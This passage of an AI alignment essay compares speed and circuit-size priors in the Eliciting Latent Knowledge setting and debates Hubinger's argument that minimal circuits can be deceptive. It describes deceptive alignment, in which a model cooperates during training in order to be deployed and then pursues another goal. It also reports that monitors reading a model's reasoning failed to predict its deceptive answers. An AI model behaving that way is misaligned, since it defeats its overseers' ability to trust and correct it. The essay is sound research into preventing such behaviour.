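On these numbers, the charge helps least where the AI's variables are furthest from human ones. Harder training questions would improve the translator's chances. If the simulator needed 10¹⁵ steps per question, the translator would be faster than the simulator with up to 10¹⁴ variables. But the prior would still favour the lookup table over a translator with a billion variables unless there were more than about 300 million training questions.

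The charge can even do harm. Suppose the predictor tracks 10 billion particles, and a 50,000-bit test, applied to each particle in turn, is enough to find a diamond. At 10 steps per particle, the translator needs 10¹¹ steps. With no charge for time, the prior strongly favours the translator because it is a twentieth of the simulator's length, but a charge above about 10⁻⁵ bits per step makes the prior favour the simulator.

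A separate charge for the predictor's own running time might lead it to replace the particles with a few coarse variables, and so make the translator faster. Whether the translator also stays short depends on how closely those variables match the ones humans use. If the predictor instead stores a huge number of unrelated shortcuts, the translator may have to handle each one separately.

**Circuit size**, which Hubinger suggested as a charge that needs no tuning, gives the translator a better chance in this example. A program needs bits to specify which variable it reads, but a circuit does this with a wire, and circuit size doesn't count wires. If each step and each bit of the lookup table takes one gate, the simulator has a billion gates and the table has 100 million. The translator then has the smallest circuit when there are up to 10 million variables.

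### Does the fastest program leave time for deception?

A charge for computing time might also prevent a more serious failure, in which a model behaves well during training only so that people will deploy it, and then pursues a different goal. Such a model has to both work out that it should cooperate for now and check whether training is over. A model whose goal is to do the task can skip both steps. But *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that a model with memory could work out once that it should cooperate, and look up that conclusion afterwards.

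*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that language models became more honest when they reasoned before answering, so less computation doesn't always mean more honesty. The content of the reasoning doesn't seem to explain this, since automated raters that read it could predict deceptive answers no better than chance. Deceptive answers were also less stable than honest ones, and small changes to the input or the model's internal activity often made them honest. This evidence is only indirectly relevant, because it concerns how long a trained model reasons, not which model a time charge would select in training.

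Hubinger's main objection is in an earlier essay, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* It treats the smallest circuit that performs well on a task as the fastest program for it, and argues in three steps:

1. For some sets of tasks, the fastest solution is to learn. If each task is to classify images according to a new set of examples, the smallest circuit may be one that trains a model on the examples and then runs it.
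2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the learning produces a deceptive model.
3. Combine the tasks into a single one that begins by drawing one of them at random. The same circuit is the smallest for the combined task, so the smallest circuit for a single task can produce deceptive behaviour.

The fastest search doesn't generally find the fastest model. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates for a million steps each, then runs the best one for another million. The final run takes about 0.1% of the total time. Finding a model that runs twice as fast would save 0.05%, but testing one more candidate would add 0.1%. So, as in Christiano's argument about delegation, charging for the whole search's computing time doesn't determine which model the search selects, and a reporter that learns how to answer as it runs could end up with a human simulator.

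One commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the assumptions in the first two steps. Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that a circuit that already contained the right policy would be faster than one that had to learn it, and that people use machine learning only because they can't write such a policy down. Hubinger replied that storing a separate answer for every case becomes too inefficient when there are enough cases. For example, repeatedly moving downhill is hard to beat as a method for finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. Hubinger's reply seems right for very varied tasks, but it doesn't show that the learned model would be deceptive.

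A stricter prior could make the inner parts fast too. Suppose a circuit may copy its inputs but may use each intermediate result only once. The parts that solve different tasks then can't share any gates, so the smallest circuit for all the tasks has to contain the smallest circuit for each one. But the circuit also has to recompute a result every time it needs it. If each of 30 steps uses the previous result twice, the circuit needs about half a billion copies of the first step.
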